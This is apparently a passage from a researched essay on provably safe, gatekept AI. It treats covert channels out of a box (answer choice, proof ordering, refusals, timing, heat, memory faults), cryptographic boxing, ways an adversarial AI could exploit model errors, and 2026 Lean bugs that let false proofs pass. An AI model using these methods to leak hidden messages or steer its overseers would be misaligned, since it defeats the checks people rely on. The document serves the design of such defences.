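Sixty-seven bits a day is about fourteen letters of the alphabet, or three kilobytes a year. At that rate, an AI could leak a 128-bit encryption key in two days, but it could not leak a large model's weights in any period that matters. Whether the channel is tolerable therefore depends on what the AI knows and how much harm a very short message could do.

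### Proving that the answer is unique

Ammann's remedy is to make the AI prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per question, or 24 bits over a day of hourly questions.

The remedy works best for answers like Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. Both are prime, and a number has only one set of prime factors, so an AI asked for them can choose only their order. That order could carry one bit, which a rule that the smaller factor comes first removes. Dalrymple describes the same steps in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his posts under that name. He starts with unique answers, then considers answers that differ only in unimportant ways, which a program can convert to a standard form. If no such form is easy to compute, he suggests keeping the solution inside the box.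 Users would only ask it questions, such as what to do next, and would have to prove that every equivalent version of the solution gives the same reply.

Most tasks don't have a single right answer, but designers can create one by adding a rule, such as "add as much as is safe" for the reservoir. The only correct setting at level 80 is then 6, which the gatekeeper can confirm by subtraction. But the gatekeeper could also work out the answer by subtraction, so the AI no longer contributes anything. The remedy is useful only when the single right answer is hard to find but much easier to check.

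Computer scientists have studied when that is possible. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) consider a verifier with limited computing time that exchanges messages with an untrusted prover of unlimited power. They require that, whatever the prover does, the verifier very probably ends up with one particular solution or none. This is nearly Ammann's condition, although their aim was to make repeated runs agree, not to confine anything.

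One of their examples is finding a large clique, which in a social network would be a big group of people who all know one another. The verifier can easily check a proposed group by looking at each pair. But the network may contain many such groups, and the prover can offer any of them. If the verifier requires the one that comes first alphabetically, the prover also has to rule out every group that comes earlier.

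A short exchange of messages probably can't establish this for any NP-complete problem, a class that includes finding large cliques and many kinds of scheduling. Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that if it could, the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of ever harder classes of problems, would collapse to its third level, which few experts expect. Longer exchanges can establish it, but the honest prover may then need far more computing power. A short exchange is enough for some other problems, such as singling out one way of matching up two identical networks whose members have different labels. For others, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which confirming the one approved solution takes much less time than the best known way of finding a solution.

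These results are about the worst cases in an infinite family of problems, so a particular schedule for a particular power grid might still have an easy uniqueness proof. But they give a reason to expect uniqueness to be harder to prove than safety. A safety proof is about the plan the AI submitted, while a uniqueness proof is about every other plan as well.

### Limiting the choice instead

If requiring uniqueness is too strict, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice, which is roughly the average number of bits it conveys. Dalrymple similarly would count the strategies that satisfy the specification but behave differently from one another, and limit the channel to a very low rate. He suggested that two bits a day might be acceptable, which would let the AI choose among only four distinct strategies each day.

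Many tasks have far more acceptable strategies than that. For these, Dalrymple suggests leaving part of the choice to chance. The designers start from a fixed set of odds over the correct answers. The AI may shift the odds a limited amount, and a trusted source of randomness then makes the draw. If q(u) is the original chance of setting u and p(u) is its chance after the AI's shift, the size of the shift in bits is

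D = Σ p(u) log₂( p(u) / q(u) )

and the AI's choice of odds can convey no more than the largest D the designers allow.

Suppose each of the reservoir's seven settings starts with a one in seven chance. To choose the setting every time, an AI would need a D of 2.8 bits, the full capacity of the channel. With an allowance of about half a bit, it could raise the chance of its chosen setting from one in seven to one in two. The leak falls from 67 bits a day to about 12, but in half of all hours the reservoir gets one of the other six settings at random. Those settings are all safe, though some may be a poor choice for the city.

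Dalrymple wrote that he had not worked out all the details. Replying to him, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving expected the computing time to grow as the permitted leak ε shrinks, typically by a factor like log(1/ε). He thought about a bit per sentence might be achievable in practice, which would let a thousand sentences carry a thousand bits. Designers could then guarantee little more than that the AI was not smuggling out a gigabyte. The factor Irving mentions grows slowly, since reducing ε from a thousandth of a bit to a millionth only doubles it. The computing time needed to establish any bound at all for a complicated task may matter more.

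A limit on entropy restricts only an average, so it also allows rare, large messages. Suppose an AI gives the expected answer 99 times in 100 and otherwise picks one of 1,024 alternatives. The entropy of its choice is only about 0.18 bits, but when it picks an alternative, a reader learns at least ten bits. A cap on the number of permitted outputs doesn't have this loophole.

Joe Collman, another of Dalrymple's correspondents, doubts that reducing any one simple quantity makes a system safer. He was discussing penalties on complexity, and he conceded that an extreme reduction might work but expected that the system would then do nothing useful. The same doubt applies to reducing entropy. A leak of two bits a day would expose very little stolen data, but it could easily tell an accomplice when to act.

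### Certificates, refusals and timing

The limit of log₂(k) applies only to the output itself. The AI also writes a certificate, and a proof usually has many valid versions. If a long proof has a thousand places where either of two steps could come first, the AI can encode a thousand bits in their order, far more than in the valve setting. Making the answer unique doesn't prevent this. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their protocols guarantee a single solution but leave the prover more than one successful strategy, unlike protocols that allow the prover only one.

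The simple defence is for the checker to read the certificate, report a single verdict and delete it. But investigators might want the certificate after an accident. They could keep a sealed copy for another checking program to read, as long as no person or ordinary computer sees it.

Refusals also add to the channel's capacity. At level 80 the AI can ask for 10 units, knowing that the gatekeeper will refuse and open the drain. This adds an eighth outcome that someone watching the reservoir could see, so the limit rises from 2.8 to 3 bits for that hour. If the operators' log also records what the AI asked for, its readers can distinguish all eleven settings from 0 to 10, which raises the limit to about 3.5 bits.

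The timing of an answer can carry a much longer hidden message. Suppose the answer is unique but may arrive in any second of the hour. Counting the option to decline, the AI has 3,601 possibilities, or 11.8 bits an hour. Ammann's figure of one bit is therefore correct only if the time of the reply is fixed. Fixing it is easy when nobody needs the answer early. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a filter that accepts the AI's message only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten minutes.

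### Whether a message needs a reader

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes putting an unverified driving system behind a gate of proven code. In the discussion of the post, one commenter warned that a guard program would have to understand every encoding a language model could write in, so designers would need to limit the number of bits the guard couldn't account for. Another doubted that hidden messages matter much, because a message is useful only if something outside can find and interpret it, and if outside systems can do that, the gate should be able to as well.

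That answer is reasonable if the sender and the reader share no secret. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* makes the same point about steganography in general, since without a secret key a watcher can find the message by running the reader's procedure. If they share a key, the AI can scramble its message so that the valve settings look random to anyone without the key.

An AI might have such a secret without anyone giving it one. Dalrymple's workflow uses several copies of one frontier model, whose shared training gives them the same information. One copy setting the valve and another reading the logs might independently arrive at the same code. This is speculation, but the designers can't rule it out by looking for messages they can read. A system built later could also read the message, because logs last for years.

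The checker in a gatekeeper also doesn't test for hidden messages. Designers could add a program that does, but it would be a fallible detector with no proof behind it. Counting outputs gives a limit that applies to every possible code and reader, so designers can use it without settling this argument.

### Heat, faults and the rest of the machine

None of these limits applies to the third channel. A sceptic of one early gatekeeper proposal argued that the approach must fail because the AI could vary the temperature of its processor and so affect the air conditioning. The sceptic thought that excluding such signals would require proofs about the AI, the gatekeeper, the power supply and the air conditioner together, down to the equations of quantum mechanics. The proposer agreed that these were standard objections to boxing, and asked whether the approach might still be useful as a stopgap.

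The objection combines two dangers. Physical effects could carry information out of the box, and they could also damage the gatekeeper. For example, heavy activity in one part of a memory chip can flip bits in another, and a flipped bit in the checker might turn a rejection into an acceptance. The AI would then get an unsafe action approved without needing anyone to read a hidden message.

The sceptic is right that the proofs don't cover timing or hardware. The model Moon and Varshney use for the containment layer also omits concurrency and side channels, so protection in all four areas has to come from ordinary security engineering.

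| What current proofs usually leave out | Ordinary protection |
|---|---|
| File or network access that bypasses the interface | A sandbox, and no network hardware beyond what the task needs |
| The time at which answers arrive | Release at fixed times |
| Traces in a processor or memory that programs share | A separate computer for the checker |
| Heat, radio waves and power use | Shielding, with separate power and cooling |
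| Hardware faults | Error-correcting memory and a second, independently built checker |

These measures weaken a signal without proving it absent, and Lampson's point about noisy channels still holds. The approach may work anyway, because a signal that needs ten years to deliver a password is not much use to an AI that its operators replace every few months. But the guarantee is then partly an engineering judgement, which gets harder as the AI gets better at exploiting physics.

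It may also be possible to keep the AI ignorant of its own hardware. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* argues that a suitable sandbox could prevent a program from learning anything through side channels, so that it has only the data people give it. A program with fixed inputs and no clock computes the same results on a hot processor as on a cold one, at least while the hardware works correctly. Such an AI would struggle to design a signal for equipment it knows nothing about. But the sandbox does not stop heat from carrying a signal out, and the AI might already have read about processors in its training data.

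Tegmark sets a much higher standard in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he says he wants the laws of physics to make harm impossible, however intelligent the AI is. Today's proofs about software fall well short of this because they take the hardware's behaviour for granted. The post on self-driving cars concedes that its kind of guarantee wouldn't stop a strongly superhuman AI from inventing and exploiting new physics.

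### Encrypted boxes and short lists

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposed dealing with heat and radiation by encrypting the AI, which doesn't depend on shielding. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to run an encrypted program without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the secret key can read it. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown that such schemes exist if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for computers to solve.

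The argument for safety is by contradiction. If the AI could detectably change its computer's heat or radio waves, someone watching the computer could tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same length. But secure encryption makes it infeasible to tell any two such programs apart, so the AI can't have a detectable effect.

The AI writes its answer in encrypted form, and the operators destroy the AI. An automatic test runs on the answer while it is still encrypted, and the operators decrypt one bit, which shows whether the answer passed. In Christiano's example, the answer is the code of a second AI, and the test checks whether that AI is friendly. If it passes, the operators run the second AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

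He acknowledged that homomorphic encryption was very inefficient and that computations with the secret key could leak it through radiation. Handling the key on a quantum computer might prevent this leak. The security also depends on an unproven assumption about which problems are hard. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a later attempt to avoid that assumption with schemes that work only on quantum computers.

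Encryption does not restrict which permitted answer an AI chooses. Christiano wrote that an AI could therefore influence people by choosing which of several solutions to provide. He noted that problems with a unique, checkable answer avoid this. Ammann also recommended such problems, about fifteen years later.

His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, proposes a way to get a long answer from a hostile AI one bit at a time. The operators ask the AI for a one-symbol proof of some theorem, then a two-symbol proof, and so on until it succeeds. They then ask for a proof of that length starting with 0, or failing that with 1, and continue through the remaining symbols. The filter sees each proof but tells the operators only whether it is valid. They end up with the alphabetically first of the shortest valid proofs, so the AI did not choose which proof they got. A faster version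 needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. It adds random constraints until only one solution is left, then lets the operators see that solution in full.

The filter checks every proof, so the AI can't fake a success, but it can fake a failure by staying silent. Suppose some valid proofs start with 0 and others with 1. An AI that prefers the second kind can stay silent when asked for a proof starting with 0, then supply one starting with 1. By repeating this, it can steer the operators to whichever valid proof it likes. Christiano had relied on rewards and punishments to keep the AI honest. Readers replied that one AI might accept punishment to help later ones escape, and he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Ammann's version avoids this failure because it requires a proof of uniqueness and doesn't treat the AI's silence as evidence that no other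 answer exists.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Oxford paper on oracles, later proposed a simpler device, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers people wrote in advance. A choice among sixteen answers carries at most four bits, and nobody has to prove that only one of them is right. The reservoir's seven settings are already such a list. But people can't list a drug that nobody has discovered yet, so the device doesn't help when the AI's job is to think of something new.

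## Whether safe outputs can add up to an unsafe plan

An AI that can only choose from a short list may still choose many times, and a long series of approved outputs could carry out a plan that nobody would have approved. Early critics of boxing raised this worry about a human guard who judges every answer correctly. The worry applies equally to a proof checker if each proof covers only one output.

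A proof that each output is safe on its own doesn't show that a sequence of outputs is safe, or that several systems are safe together. A gatekeeper could instead check the whole sequence, such as everything an AI does in a year, or the joint effect of several systems, such as two reservoirs on the same river.

Suppose an AI office assistant is allowed to read files and send emails. Reading the payroll file doesn't reveal anything to outsiders, and neither does an email from an assistant that has read nothing confidential. But an assistant that reads the payroll file and then sends an email can leak everyone's salary. A rule against sending email after reading a file would prevent this. Two assistants could still leak the salaries without breaking the rule if one copied them from the file into a shared calendar and the other, which had never opened a file, emailed the calendar to a customer.

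### Rules about a sequence of actions

Computer scientists have a precise account of the rules that a gatekeeper with a memory can enforce. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. (If the program stops, its last state repeats for ever.) A property is a set of runs, and P is a safety property if it meets this condition:

if a run is outside P, then it has a finite opening such that every run with the same opening is also outside P

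Breaking the rule means that something bad happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can put it right. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. The bad thing is the first network write that follows a read. To prevent it, a gatekeeper needs to remember only whether the system has read a file yet, which takes one bit.

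In the reservoir, the water level does the same job. The gatekeeper bases each check on the current level, which reflects everything the AI has added so far. If the level starts at 80 in dry weather, the AI can add 6 units at once, or 5 and then 1, but it can't add 7 by splitting the request. The invariants that Moon and Varshney proved about their containment layer cover sequences of actions in the same way.

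Refusing actions enforces a safety property only if the gatekeeper refuses early enough, as the slow drain showed. Alpern and Schneider define another kind of property, a liveness property, as one that any unfinished run could still satisfy, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". However long a request has waited, the answer might still come, so the gatekeeper never reaches a point at which it must step in. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. If a city wants a reservoir that never rises above 90 and eventually delivers water, refusals can enforce the limit but not the delivery. A deadline would make delivery a safety property, because a missed deadline happens at a definite time, but the backup would then have to deliver the water if the AI didn't.

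Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, to mean the most important requirements on an AI system, whatever their form. A specification can therefore be about safety in their sense even if a gatekeeper cannot enforce it by refusing outputs one at a time.

### Rules about every possible run

Even a perfect memory of one run is not always enough to judge whether that run is acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a rule about the whole set of runs a system could produce. One of their examples limits the mean response time over all runs to one second. A run with a ten-second response is acceptable if 99 others take half a second each, because the mean is about 0.6 seconds. The same run would be unacceptable if the others were slow enough to push the mean above one second.

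Secrecy rules also take this form. Noninterference, for example, requires that users without clearance see the same things they would have seen if users with clearance had issued no commands. Testing this, like ruling out hidden messages in valve settings, means comparing the actual run with one that may never have happened. Clarkson and Schneider report that every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty.

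Dalrymple's sample specification limits an average over all the ways the unknowns might turn out, so neither harm to one person nor a year without harm shows whether the AI kept to the limit of one in ten thousand. The designers have to prove that the controller meets such a rule before it runs, or replace the rule with a stricter one that they can apply to each action.

A hyperproperty can also fail when a system uses fewer of its options. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. But a system that always outputs the secret bit stays within those options and reveals the secret. A rule about single runs can't fail this way, because each remaining run is still permitted. An AI that picks from a list of approved outputs narrows the options in the same way, so a proof that the list as a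 whole reveals nothing doesn't show that the AI's choice reveals nothing.

### Two reservoirs and one channel

Several systems can be dangerous together even if each has a proof that covers all future time. The reservoir's backup controller drains 6 units an hour. Suppose an identical reservoir drains into the same channel, which can carry at most 10 units an hour. If both backups run at once, they send 12 units an hour and the channel floods. Both proofs are still correct, because they cover only the reservoirs.

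Heavy rain could trigger both backups. The AIs could also trigger them by deliberately requesting so much water that the gatekeepers refuse. Two refusals in the same hour flood the channel, even though no gatekeeper has approved anything.

The designers could let only one backup drain at a time, so the channel would carry at most 6 units an hour. Computer scientists call this mutual exclusion, and it is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property. But if the backups took turns, each reservoir would lose 6 units every two hours and gain 8 in the heaviest rain, and both would slowly rise past their limits.

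Restricting each backup to 5 units an hour is better. The channel then carries at most 10 units an hour, and each level still falls by at least 1 an hour in the heaviest rain. Recovery is slower, however. Returning from 90 to 86, where the gatekeeper can start approving requests again, may take four hours instead of two.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The 5-unit limit lets the designers prove the whole arrangement safe without studying both reservoirs at once. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in 1985. The designers of each part state what they assume about its surroundings and what they guarantee about its behaviour if the assumption holds. Somebody then checks that the parts' guarantees satisfy each other's assumptions.

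Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, set out the conditions for a part with state s and input i:

φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

φ(s) means that the state is safe, α(i) means that the input meets the assumption, u gives the next state and v gives the output. The first line requires a safe state to lead to another safe state if the assumption holds. The second line requires the output to meet the guarantee γ whenever the state is safe. For a reservoir, the safe states are levels up to 90, the assumption is that rain adds at most 4 units an hour, and the guarantee is that the drain releases at most 5. The AI's requests are also inputs, but the designers assume nothing about them because the gatekeeper handles any request.

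The connections between the parts must meet two further conditions. First, the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption. Second, the guarantees must imply whatever the designers want to guarantee about the whole. Here, the channel's assumption is that at most 10 units arrive in an hour, which follows from 5 + 5 ≤ 10.

Proving each part separately saves rapidly more work as the number of parts grows. If the level is a whole number from 0 to 90, one reservoir has 91 possible levels, two have 8,281 combinations, and ten have about 4 × 10¹⁹. With suitable guarantees, the designers of ten reservoirs can prove ten separate statements and then add up the drains. If someone later replaces one reservoir's AI, the other proofs remain valid as long as that reservoir still meets its guarantee.

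Capucci and Myers also cover systems that should settle down after a disturbance. Engineers prove that such a system settles by showing that a quantity called a Lyapunov function keeps falling. Connecting the system to another can slow that fall. They call the allowance for this "slack" and show that slack adds up as engineers connect more parts. Suppose the function would fall at a rate equal to its own value, and two connections use up 40 and 50 per cent of that rate. The remaining 10 per cent is enough to prove that the system settles. A third connection that used 20 per cent would make the proof fail, even though every part still had a valid certificate of its own.

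This work makes it much clearer what has to be proved about the connections. But it is mathematics, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work. Engineers also still have to decide which guarantees to ask for. In the reservoir example, 5 units is an easy choice because 10 divides evenly between two identical drains. The operators of a power grid and a hospital may struggle to agree even on what they share.

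### When the assumptions go in a circle

Neither reservoir's guarantee depends on what the other reservoir does. In larger systems, many guarantees do depend on each other, and this circular dependence sometimes, but not always, invalidates the argument.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates both cases with a pair of tiny programs. Each program has one output, which starts at 0, and repeatedly sets it to the other program's output. Each designer can guarantee that their program's output is always 0, assuming the other's is. Both outputs do stay at 0, so the circular argument gives the right answer.

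If "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1", each designer can still give the guarantee, because a program that copies a 1 will output a 1. But neither output ever changes, because each program is waiting for the other to output a 1. The promised result never happens, even though neither designer has broken a promise.

The circular argument works for "always 0" because one program would have to change its output first, breaking its guarantee before its assumption had failed. With "eventually 1", no program has to fail first, because the failure doesn't occur at any particular instant. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission" and conclude that circular reasoning is easiest when the assumptions are safety properties.

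Two cities with neighbouring reservoirs could have the same problem. If each guarantees only that it will eventually release water to the farms downstream if the other eventually does, both can let the crops die without breaking their guarantees.

Even for safety properties, the designers have to word the guarantee carefully. "If the other city always drains at most 5, so will we" leaves a loophole, because a city could drain 6 this hour and still satisfy it if its neighbour drained 6 the next hour. Abadi and Lamport therefore require a guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. Suppose both cities accept this version. Until the first hour in which either drains more than 5, both have kept to the limit, so both guarantees still apply during that hour, and any city that exceeds the limit breaks its guarantee.

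### How small risks add up

The reservoir's limits are absolute, but many specifications allow a small probability of failure. Suppose that a gatekeeper approves actions with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ each and that the failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure in n actions is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ

For 10,000 actions, this comes to about 63 per cent. A system that takes one action an hour reaches 10,000 actions in less than fourteen months, with each approval correct by its own standard.

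The usual remedy is a shared risk budget, which limits the total risk of a whole series of actions. It relies on a simple inequality:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the risks of the separate actions. With a budget of 1 per cent for 10,000 actions, each action may carry a risk of one in a million. Alternatively, the gatekeeper can keep a running total, allow some actions to use more than others, and refuse everything once the budget runs out. The AI might then waste the budget on trivial actions and leave none for an emergency, so the designers may want to reserve part of it.

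People also have to decide how long a budget lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a yearly limit on how often harms of a given size occur. A yearly limit makes systems easier to compare, but the risk still accumulates over longer periods. If a system uses up a 1 per cent budget every year, and the years are independent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in fifty years.

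The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent, but the 63 per cent figure depends on independence. With 10,000 actions at a risk of 10⁻⁴ each, the expected number of failures is always one. If all the failures have a single cause, such as a freak storm over 10,000 reservoirs, the probability of at least one failure is only 0.01 per cent, but then every reservoir fails on the same day. If no two failures can happen together, exactly one is certain to occur. A country could cope with one flood far more easily than with 10,000 at once, so a limit on the chance of at least one failure is an inadequate measure of the danger.

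Shared causes also weaken redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 uses would, if independent, fail together once in a hundred million. If the same storm can disable both, the rate of joint failure could be as high as one in 10,000, in which case the second safeguard adds no protection.

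An AI can also create dependence by choosing when to act. Suppose rain has a 10⁻⁴ chance in any hour of exceeding the 4 units in the model, and the gatekeeper counts this risk against the budget whenever the AI fills the reservoir to the permitted maximum. If the AI does so in 1,000 hours out of 10,000, without regard to the weather, it has about a 10 per cent chance of causing an overflow. An AI that can forecast freak storms could include every stormy hour in its 1,000, which would raise the chance to 63 per cent. The gatekeeper would count the same total risk in both cases. To prevent this, the proof has to use the probability of heavy rain given everything the AI knows, or hold for any physically possible amount of rain.

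### Combinations outside the model

A gatekeeper with a memory can rule out a harmful combination if its world model describes the combination and the gatekeeper controls a step needed to complete it. But someone else often controls the last step. A chemist might ask a gatekept AI for one part of a procedure and get the rest from a textbook or a different AI. Researchers have shown that people can do harm by combining the outputs of AI models that each seem safe on their own.

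The designers could allow for outsiders by assuming the worst about them. If the operators of one reservoir know only that their neighbour may drain up to 6 units an hour, they can safely drain 4. That matches the heaviest rain, so the level would stop rising but might not fall. If the neighbour could fill the whole channel, the operators couldn't drain anything. The neighbour's guarantee to drain at most 5 gives them enough room to lower the water.

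A guarantee is much harder to get from the general public. Under a model in which people could know anything and do anything with an answer, a gatekeeper could approve very few answers.

Systems with separate gatekeepers raise a different problem. Their owners could give each other guarantees but may not know that they need to. If the two reservoirs belong to different cities, each city might certify its own without knowing about the other. If the specification rules out flooding downstream, a model that omits the channel is incomplete by Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, but the proof checker will still accept the proof.

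In his first thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple addressed part of this problem by calling for models that connect across domains. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. One AI might prove that its lockdown plan keeps infections below a limit, while another proves that it can balance the grid under ordinary demand. In a connected model, the lockdown's effect on demand would feed into the grid model, and the second proof would fail if demand were no longer ordinary. Dalrymple wanted people and AI assistants to build models separately in a common language and join them later, with no fixed list of the kinds of things a model may contain. Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, supply some of the mathematics for joining models.

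A common language lets people connect two models but doesn't show which ones need connecting. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, and checking every pair might still not be enough. If a third identical reservoir shared the channel and each backup were limited to 5 units, any two would send at most 10, so every pair would pass, but all three together could send 15. No choice of limits would solve this for a long spell of the heaviest rain, because each reservoir has to drain at least 4 units an hour to keep its level from rising, for a total of 12. The cities would need a bigger channel or a lower starting level.

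Dalrymple wanted the programme's safety specifications to focus on harm caused from within the system, a narrower goal than preventing every harmful combination.

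## How a valid proof can still permit harm

Vinge and Yudkowsky both warned that people can't foresee what a more capable mind will do. A proof removes part of this worry. The reservoir's gatekeeper keeps the water at or below 90 even if the AI's requests follow a plan nobody has thought of, because the proof covers every permitted setting of the valve and every amount of rain up to 4 units an hour. But it doesn't cover rain of 5 units, or a way of raising the water that bypasses the valve. Nor does it cover any strategy that depends on something outside the world model, and people are no better at foreseeing such strategies than before.

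*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why a typical safety statement, that no input ever leads to a violation, must be true if it is proved from axioms that don't contradict each other. If the statement were false, some input would cause a violation, and a finite calculation could confirm it. The same axioms could prove the result of that calculation, so they would contradict each other. But the statement is about a mathematical model of how a program runs, and the proof doesn't show that the real machine matches the model.

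### Three failures in the reservoir

Suppose rain can add 9 units an hour, while the model allows at most 4. At level 80 the AI asks for 6 and the gatekeeper approves, since 80 + 6 + 4 = 90. After an hour of the heaviest real rain, the level is

80 + 6 + 9 = 95

The backup controller then stops the inflow and drains 6 units an hour, but the rain adds 9, so the water still rises by 3 an hour, to 98 and then 101. The designers had proved that the backup could always lower the water, but their proof used the same wrong figure for rain as the check, so both the check and the backup fail.

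Correcting the number tightens the rule to h + u + 9 ≤ 90, so at level 80 the AI may add only 1 unit. The city also needs a larger drain, because closing the valve won't help if rain comes in faster than the drain can remove it. The drain would have to carry 11 units an hour to keep the old margin of 2.

A specification can omit a harm even if the model is accurate. The reservoir's specification only limits the water level to 90. At level 50, the AI may add 10 units in an hour, and with 4 units of rain the water would rise by 14, to 64. If that sudden rise drowns somebody on the bank, the AI has still met the specification.

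The checker can also accept a false proof. Suppose it stores its sum in a single byte, which holds whole numbers up to 255 and then starts again from 0. At level 80 the AI asks for 200 units. The true sum is 284, but the byte holds 28, so the gatekeeper approves the request. The valve opens fully and adds 10 units, and with 4 units of rain the level reaches 94.

Better rainfall records would reveal the error in the model but not the missing rule about sudden rises. A second checker might catch the faulty sum, but it would approve the other two requests because their proofs are valid.

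### Errors that an AI can choose

It is tempting to treat a small error in the model as a small risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an ε of one in ten thousand and 1,000 steps, this is about 90 per cent.

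The bound is correct only if ε applies to the actions the AI takes, which may not be typical ones. Suppose the gatekeeper would approve any of a million controllers, and the model is wrong about one of them. A controller picked at random would have a one in a million chance of being the dangerous one. An AI that knew about the error and wanted to exploit it would submit that controller every time. Random testing would help little, since a sample of a thousand approved controllers has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including the dangerous one.

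An AI that knows of an error is therefore more dangerous than chance. For example, the AI that could forecast freak storms could fill the reservoir in exactly the hours when they hit.

An AI with no wish to cause harm can also end up where the model is weakest. If its developers reward it for storing water, it will keep the reservoir as full as the rule permits, which is when an error in the rainfall figure matters most.

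The world may also change after people have modelled it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers who get used to self-driving cars might become more aggressive around them. They raise this as a weakness of road tests, but it would equally undermine a proof that assumed the old way of driving.

### Wrong models and specifications in verified software

Formal descriptions turn out to contain mistakes even for software, which should be the easiest case because engineers design both the program and the machine it runs on.

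*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how a team used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof, which covers the compiled program byte by byte, has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel, as well as one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that the proof relies on. It is encouraging that using the model exposed its error, but a team whose proof didn't involve that part of the model would have kept trusting it.

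Some mistakes are in the code that a verified program relies on, which the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib by feeding it large numbers of odd or damaged inputs. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Attackers can often exploit this kind of memory error.

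Specifications can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One program implements FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging encryption keys that should resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, but the agent's encoding routine always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest size. The prover accepted every proof, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only tests with known answers for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

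*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) analyses a specification that would permit sabotage. The specification requires that whenever a certain checker accepts a proof, the proof's conclusion is true. It never requires the checker to accept anything, so a checker that rejected valid proofs on seeing a hidden trigger would satisfy it. In a gatekeeper, anyone who knew the trigger could force the backup to take over whenever they chose. The sabotaged checker is hypothetical, but the paper concludes that no automatic test in its process would stop one, and that people have to catch it by reviewing the specification.

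Similarly, in Moon and Varshney's experiment, a rule about approved tools was useless because the list it applied to was always empty. A few reported cases can't show how common these mistakes are. But FrodoKEM had an official standard and known answers to compare with. Someone specifying harm to people has neither, so a comparable mistake could go unnoticed until it hurt somebody.

### False proofs that checkers accepted

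In the summer of 2026, several people found ways to make Lean accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so an AI with such a proof could "prove" any controller safe. The bugs were in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, or in the runtime beneath it.

Lean (2026) credits the first of these discoveries to Patrick Hulin, working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Days later, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Ramana Kumar had found in the handling of nested data types. In August, they fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models.

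Precautions for checking possibly dishonest proofs have worked unevenly. People can run comparator, a tool that keeps the author's code away from the kernel, and they can also use independent checkers such as nanoda and lean4lean.

| Bug in Lean | Fixed in 2026 | Effect of separate checking |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in some definitions | 22 July | Comparator was not affected |
| Missing check on nested data types | 28 July | Comparator was affected; nanoda was not |
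| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | 21 August | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Faulty test for whether a term is a proposition | 21 August | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not have |
| Counter that overflowed | 21 August | Nanoda was not affected |

The equality bug was a subtle fault of this kind. The kernel's test for whether two expressions mean the same thing sometimes misses a true match. It might therefore match A with B and B with C, but fail to match A with C. To save time, the kernel stored matching expressions in groups, so after making the first two matches it would also accept A and C. This meant the result of a comparison could depend on earlier ones. A specially built input exploited this to define an object whose description disagreed with its behaviour, and derived False from the disagreement.

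The overflowing 32-bit counter resembles the one-byte sum in the reservoir. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter start again from zero, corrupt the kernel's memory and get a false proof accepted.

Independent checkers help, since two programs rarely share a bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both his bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in an older version of nanoda. Two checkers therefore protect less against a deliberate attack than their separate error rates would suggest.

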